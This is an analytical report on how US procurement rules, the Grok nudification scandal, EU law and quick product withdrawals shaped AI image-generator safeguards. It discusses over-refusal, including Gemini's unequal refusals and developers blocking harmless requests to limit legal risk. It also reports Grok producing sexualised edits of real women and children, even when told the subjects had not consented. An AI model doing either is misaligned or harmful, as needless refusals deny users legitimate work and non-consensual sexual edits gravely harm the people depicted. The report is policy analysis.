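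The exception at the end matters because it might let a developer with a political slant satisfy part of the neutrality principle by publishing its instructions. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money, to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. OpenAI's Model Spec is roughly this kind of document.

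The order applies only to federal purchases of models that answer in natural language. Imagen 2, which drew the popes and the soldiers, would not have been covered by itself, but the chatbot that passed requests to it would have been. Trump left OMB to decide what agencies should consider before applying the principles to other kinds of model, and told it to make exceptions for national security systems.

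### What agencies must ask vendors

OMB's guidance was due within 120 days, by 20 November, but the office's director, Russell Vought, issued it on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) keeps the principles almost unchanged but omits the words "such as DEI". The memo contains no example from Gemini either.

Vought required agencies to include terms on the principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report answers that violated the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract under an option. Models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence are exempt, though the agency should still check them. The guidance expires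 after two years unless OMB extends it.

Most of the memo is about paperwork. Agencies must request four things from every vendor and may request more, depending on how they plan to use the model:

| What the vendor supplies | Must agencies ask? | Would it have revealed Gemini's faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Unlikely, since it covers what users may do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Only if the developer had tested for them |
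| User guides | Yes | Unlikely |
| A channel for complaints | Yes | Only after users had seen them |
| System prompts | No | Yes, if a prompt told the model to vary people |
| Types of output that filters restrict | No | Perhaps, if the list was detailed |
| Results of bias tests | No | Yes, with suitable prompts |

Large developers already publish most of the compulsory items. Vought's example of a bias test gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency could test image models the same way by requesting a white couple and a Black couple and comparing the answers. This would have exposed Gemini's unequal refusals in minutes. But vendors have to supply such results only if the agency asks, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the guidance when it reported that OMB had directed vendors to measure and disclose political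 bias.

The guidance covers image tools in a single sentence, under which agencies should, where practicable, use it to decide what documents to request when they buy tools that generate images or voices. Its demands are therefore lightest for image generators, even though the government was responding to a scandal about images.

The penalties could still be serious. Vought told agencies to state in their contracts that the relevant requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor would then pay for removing its model. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the word "material" could also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that submits false invoices can owe three times the government's losses.

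Merve Hickok (2026) doubted that agencies would learn much, arguing in Lawfare that the guidance let vendors evaluate themselves and gave existing contracts too little scrutiny. The objection to self-evaluation is strong, because a developer chooses its own prompts and grader. Outsiders can learn little from such tests, including Google's published comparisons of unjustified refusals.

### The contract clause of 2026

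The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, wrote the most demanding version of these rules. On 6 March 2026, five days before agencies had to update their policies, it published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

The draft went well beyond disclosure. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), it would have let the government run automated tests for compliance with the principles and suspend a model that failed. A vendor could have lost its contract and been required to pay for the model's removal. Under another provision, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

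That provision was the closest any government came to ordering developers to recalibrate their safeguards. It would have required a developer to help with tasks it normally declines if a federal agency asked. But the Gemini pictures probably had little to do with it. Mondaq's account traced the provision to a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded that a vendor accept "any lawful use" of its model. The vendor would not give up its safety restrictions, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

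*Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from civil rights organisations, asked GSA to strengthen and expand the rules, whereas contractors wanted fewer obligations. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it as applying to contractors that process government data through language models. Contractors thought the revision was better but still wanted changes, according to *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections, including to the unbiased AI principles.

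GSA issued the clause around the start of October for immediate use in new contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking. The agency had incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

Vought's guidance still requires agencies to include terms on the principles in their contracts, whatever GSA's clause contains. As of early October 2026, seven months after the deadline for new policies, there was no sign that any agency had ended or suspended a contract for violating the principles. The public record does not show whether this is because every vendor complied or because nobody checked.

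### Is the order itself political pressure?

Critics of the order argued that the government was doing what it accused developers of doing. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objected that agencies would withhold contracts from companies whose models did not fit the agencies' own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality. It predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

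The text of the order gives this objection some support, because DEI is the only ideology it names. Trump's definition of DEI also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of academic research. A model that accurately summarised this research would meet the order's truth-seeking principle, but an official might decide that it breached the neutrality principle. A cautious vendor could avoid the problem by limiting its model's answers about race, which would be a new kind of over-refusal.

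The government's main answer is that it is only a customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) added that he was protecting Americans from outputs that were already biased. On this view, the order removes politics that the developers introduced.

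A buyer may reasonably insist on accuracy, and few people would want a government archive to use a chatbot that invents female senators. A demand for neutrality is harder to justify, because a government with its own political interests decides what counts as neutral. Trump also made clear at the signing that he hoped to influence more than purchases, encouraging "all American companies" to reject what he called "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

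Jordan was then investigating whether the Biden administration had used informal pressure to change AI models' outputs. Trump's remarks and the threat of lost contracts would also deserve an inquiry by the standard Jordan applied to Biden's officials, who had asked companies to study harmful bias.

Vought's guidance weakens the objection in practice. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* treats it mainly as a set of disclosure rules. The guidance sets no target for how a model should answer any political question, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A later administration could keep the same structure but apply a different idea of neutrality, so conservatives also have a reason to be wary of it.

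### Disclosure or a different calibration?

Vought's guidance mainly requires disclosure. It doesn't require agencies to measure how often a model wrongly refuses, and it sets no maximum rate. Agencies may choose to ask for benchmark scores on helpfulness, which could capture some refusals.

Refusal may even be an easy way to comply. A chatbot that declines every question about politicians makes no false statement and favours no party, so Gemini's limits on election answers would probably satisfy both principles. The order would discourage refusals that treat groups unequally, like those in Trump's second example, but a developer could correct these without refusing less overall. User complaints and improved training are more plausible causes of lower refusal rates than the order.

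The order could matter more for diversification. To satisfy the truth-seeking principle, a developer has to stop its model from drawing female popes, which requires distinguishing better between prompts. Trump's definition of DEI is broader and includes any "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". It makes no distinction between "a pope" and "a farmer", so a vendor that varies the race or sex of farmers could be in breach unless it discloses the instruction. The simplest way to avoid that risk is to stop diversifying altogether.

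That would leave users with whatever the model draws by default, which in Balestri's tests was nearly always a white person. An agency that looked only for deliberate manipulation would find nothing wrong with this, because the developer had not intended it.

Vendors can also limit the effect on users outside the government. Vought suggested that agencies ask about controls such as system instructions that a customer can add to the developer's own. A company could use these instructions to give federal employees a model that never varies people's race, without changing its public chatbot.

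## Did later image scandals push labs back towards caution?

Later scandals did make AI companies more cautious, but mainly about sexual images of real people and the use of their faces without permission. The largest scandal began in late December 2025, when X users had the chatbot Grok remove the clothes from photographs of women and children. Those images did far more harm than Gemini's had, but xAI, Grok's developer, acted more slowly than Google had and changed less. In July 2026, Meta and Google each withdrew an image feature within days of launching it.

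### How users made the Grok images

xAI added an image generator to Grok in mid-August 2024, six months after Google's pause, and put few restrictions on it. Two weeks later Google let Gemini draw people again, but barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

By May 2025 some users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and by the end of December this had become a trend on X. A user supplied a photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account replied publicly with the edited picture. Some users asked for sexualised poses, and others for blood and bruises.

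Apps that "nudify" photographs had existed for years, but Grok made the abuse easier because users of X needed no separate app and it published the result immediately. A filter against named people, like the one Google had described for Imagen 2, would have been little use here because the photograph already identifies the person and the user can just write "her" in the prompt. To stop such edits, a safeguard has to examine the uploaded picture, the request and the finished image together.

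xAI had few people working on this. Its safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She argues that Grok's guardrails were not missing by accident, and that xAI had removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

### How many images were there?

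All the figures are estimates, and they measure different things. On 2 January 2026 Reuters reviewed ten minutes of requests to Grok and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour if that pace was typical. A separate analysis of 24 hours from 5 to 6 January estimated 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or about 160,000 in a day. Reuters counted only one kind of request, and the trend may have grown between the two counts.

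The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 images of child sexual abuse over the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, according to the news site Eunews. Vergnolle cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of children. Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, 1.7 times the rate in the other analysis.

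The number of children is harder to establish because researchers had to judge age from appearance. One analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That group may include 18-year-old adults, and most of the 400 or so pictures were not the kind of sexual image that caused the outcry. Thirty showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

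Grok's own website and app produced more graphic material than its public replies on X. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 800 items from the website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. The researchers could analyse only the items they recovered, so the share may not hold for everything users made.

### What xAI restricted

Musk first treated the matter as a joke. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI sent journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

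On 9 January xAI stopped Grok's account on X from posting images for users who didn't pay. Subscribers could still request them, and anyone could still edit pictures with a button on X, or on Grok's website and app. Charging for a feature may deter casual users, and it leaves a payment record that could help the police, but the change did not make Grok any better at recognising abuse.

Governments then began to block the chatbot. Indonesia was the first, on 10 January, followed by Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access within about three weeks. The Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia after X announced further safety measures.

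xAI's main restriction came on 14 January, when it announced that users of X could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. Musk had said earlier that day that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "Literally zero". His denial was narrower than the complaint, since many of the pictures showed children or adults in bikinis or transparent clothes.

xAI's response was the closest to withdrawal of the three described earlier, because it switched off one kind of edit for everyone on X, at least officially. This could have stopped a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue, but few people would object to that while strangers were using the tool to undress schoolgirls in photos.

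The restriction also had gaps. In late January, verified X users and people using Grok's separate app could still make such images. Reuters found that Grok generated sexualised pictures even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

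These results show that Grok's failure differed from that of an overly loose filter, because a model told explicitly that someone has not consented does not need subtle judgement to refuse. Either xAI had not trained Grok to treat consent as relevant, or its rule on consent did not apply in every version of the product.

### Many investigations, few decisions

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. Ofcom could fine X £18 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever is greater, according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. In a severe case, a court could also order internet providers to block X in Britain.

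Nine months later, the case was still undecided. Ofcom reported on 14 October that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it must first issue a provisional view and let X respond.

Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made with Grok's standalone service, because Britain's Online Safety Act, written mainly for material that users post, has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Ofcom still obtained changes by talking to the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI. Users with British internet addresses can no longer make, view or share pornographic images on the service, and its companion chatbots should no longer hold sexually explicit conversations with them. Some of these changes go well beyond the original complaint, because they also restrict pornography that depicts no real person.

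In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her criticism of X's risk assessments.

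She found that none of the three annual reports X had filed mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. If the Commission accepts X's omission, a platform could avoid scrutiny of its riskiest feature by treating it as a separate product.

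Other authorities opened cases too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a formal inquiry in February, and Irish police had 244 investigations under way by early March, about half concerning child sexual abuse material. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an inquiry, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* by the law firm CMS. French police searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider criminal investigation, and Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April.

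In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the deepfakes. Three Tennessee teenagers sued the company over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and Baltimore sued it under consumer protection law.

Canada's privacy commissioner ruled sooner than most regulators, finding in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. But xAI had changed its product months before any regulator in Britain or at the European Commission ruled on whether it had broken the law. The blocks, the publicity and the threat of penalties therefore explain the January restrictions better than any actual penalty does. All three came within a few days, so their timing doesn't show which mattered most.

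### The EU ban on intimate images

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

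The link to Grok is strong. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mainly to simplify it. Eunews reported that the European Parliament announced in mid-January, at the height of the Grok scandal, that it would push for a ban on "nudifier" apps. The amendments gave Parliament a convenient place for a ban that might otherwise have needed its own law.

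Some doubted that the EU needed the ban. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already ensured a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Vergnolle similarly asks whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. Parliament prevailed, and negotiators agreed on the ban in May.

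The agreed text covers three kinds of conduct, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) and The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*:

- **Selling for the purpose.** A company may not put a system on the EU market in order to create such material.
- **Selling without protection.** A company may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.
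- **Using.** Nobody may use a system to create such material.

The second prohibition matters most for general image generators. xAI did not offer Grok solely as a nudification app, so a ban limited to such apps might not have covered it. Under the new rule, a developer can break the law by having poor safeguards, regardless of the product's intended purpose.

The law doesn't fix how strict those safeguards must be. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance. A cautious developer will probably block more than the law requires, because it would rather annoy a customer by refusing to edit a holiday photograph than risk a large fine for letting through one illegal image.

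On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps and their output off their services. It is therefore using the older law alongside the new one, at least at first. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, but it is too early to tell how firmly.

### Two quick withdrawals in July 2026

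Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta did not notify those people, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

Privacy advocates, representatives of celebrities and a Hollywood union complained, and Meta removed the feature on Friday. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey) quotes Meta's explanation that the feature "missed the mark", which is almost exactly how Google described Gemini's pictures in 2024. Meta did not withdraw Muse Image itself (Quartz, 2026). It said the Instagram feature was "no longer available" and did not offer a repaired version.

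The complaint was that the pictures used people's faces without asking, so even a flattering portrait would have been objectionable. Better filters for nudity or violence would not have resolved it, though a system that asked each person first might have.

Google had a different problem on 30 July, when it added image generation to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see. Google suggested uses such as showing Pompeii before the eruption, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026).

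The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* reported that researchers instead used the tool to generate images of nuclear sites, bomb craters and columns of refugees at real coordinates. Journalists and investigators use Google Earth to work out where photographs were taken and to debunk false ones, so a convincing fake in its style could mislead them.

Google removed the tool the next day. It told Axios, in *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), that it was working on "stronger guardrails", which suggests it hoped to bring the tool back. It also said that it had watermarked the pictures and that they did not appear in the main version of Google Earth for other users.

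That defence is weak because the watermark was invisible and only software could detect it. Screenshots would also lose some of the accompanying data, according to Fortune (2026). A visible label would have made the fakes less convincing without refusing any requests, such as one for a picture of Pompeii. Someone could crop the label out, but it would still protect people who received an unaltered copy.

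### How the cases compare

The table shows the number of days until the company first restricted the product, ignoring earlier apologies or promises. For Gemini, the count starts with the post of the German soldiers, which appeared two days before the pause, according to The Star's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024).

| Case | Fault | Time to first restriction | Kind of response | Who was harmed | Did law follow? |
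|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | False historical pictures and unequal refusals | 2 days after the soldier post | Withdrawal of all pictures of people | Users whom it misled, insulted or refused | US purchasing order, after 17 months |
| Grok, from late 2025 | Sexualised edits of real people | About 2 weeks after the trend took hold | Limit to paying users, then withdrawal of one kind of edit | Women and children in the photographs | EU ban, after 11 months |
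| Meta's Instagram feature, July 2026 | Use of people's faces without asking | 3 days after launch | Withdrawal | Owners of public accounts | None known |
| Google Earth, July 2026 | Realistic false satellite pictures | 1 day after launch | Withdrawal while Google improved its guardrails | Potentially anyone who relied on such pictures | None known |

xAI was the slowest to act, although its product did the most harm. If the count for Grok began with the first reports in May 2025, it would be eight months. Meta and Google could each remove a feature that was only days old and that few customers depended on. Image editing was a selling point for Grok, and xAI's first restriction turned part of it into something users had to buy.

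xAI also had political support that Google lacked in 2024. Musk, who had led the attacks on Gemini, accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship" when ministers discussed banning X. Sarah Rogers, an official at the US State Department, compared such a ban to Russian policy, according to City AM. A member of Congress called for sanctions on Britain if it went ahead. In the earlier cost model, these defenders reduced what each harmful picture cost xAI, and they did so without reducing the harm to the women in the pictures.

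Four famous cases are too few to show how companies generally respond. The only slow response came from a company whose owner has unusual views and unusual influence. The cases are also in the table because they caused an uproar. Adobe's Firefly produced the same kind of false history as Gemini but attracted little attention and changed little, so a list of scandals alone would overstate how often bad output leads to a correction.

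### Do the two pressures cancel out?

In the earlier model, a developer uses one filter for everything, so one kind of scandal pushes it to loosen the filter and the other to tighten it. A developer can instead set different rules for different subjects, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it allowed more pictures of public figures and hateful symbols but kept strict limits on editing photographs of children. That was nine months before the Grok trend, so OpenAI wasn't responding to it.

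The American and European rules also cover different content. Trump's order requires historical accuracy and political neutrality from vendors, and the EU ban requires them to prevent sexual images made without consent. A company can comply with both by using one model that depicts popes as men and blocks requests to undress people without their consent.

Companies have not consistently tightened their rules on real people's likenesses, though, even where they have relaxed those on history and politics. Google released Nano Banana 2, which can make pictures of users' friends and relatives, about six weeks after xAI's January restrictions. Meta launched its Instagram feature less than six months after those restrictions. Companies seem to have learned from the Grok scandal to be careful with sexual images, but not with real faces in general, and Meta then had to learn separately about permission.

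Google Earth doesn't fit the simple division either, because its fake bomb craters were political images and Google responded to them with more caution. The craters were dangerous because they looked realistic and appeared at real coordinates in a tool that people trust as evidence. The same images would be harmless in an illustrated novel. A developer who responded to the Gemini episode by relaxing every rule on political images would have missed this danger.

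Both pressures can apply to the same request. For example, a cartoonist might ask for an image of a president as the naked emperor in Hans Christian Andersen's story. This is recognisable political satire, but it also shows an identifiable person without clothes. How the EU ban treats such a cartoon may depend on the final guidelines, and a developer who is unsure can refuse the request at almost no risk.

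Crude filters could extend this caution to harmless requests from swimwear shops and from art students drawing the human figure. To test this, researchers would need to send the same harmless requests to several companies' models from before and after January 2026. If only the rules on sexual edits had tightened, the newer models would refuse more swimwear requests but would refuse requests for popes or soldiers as often as before.

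Such a test would also have to cover more than one country, because measurements from one country could miss a change made only in another. SpaceXAI's latest limits on pornographic images apply to people with British internet addresses, so a request refused in Leeds may succeed in Texas. Companies that can vary their rules by country have less need to choose between the two pressures.
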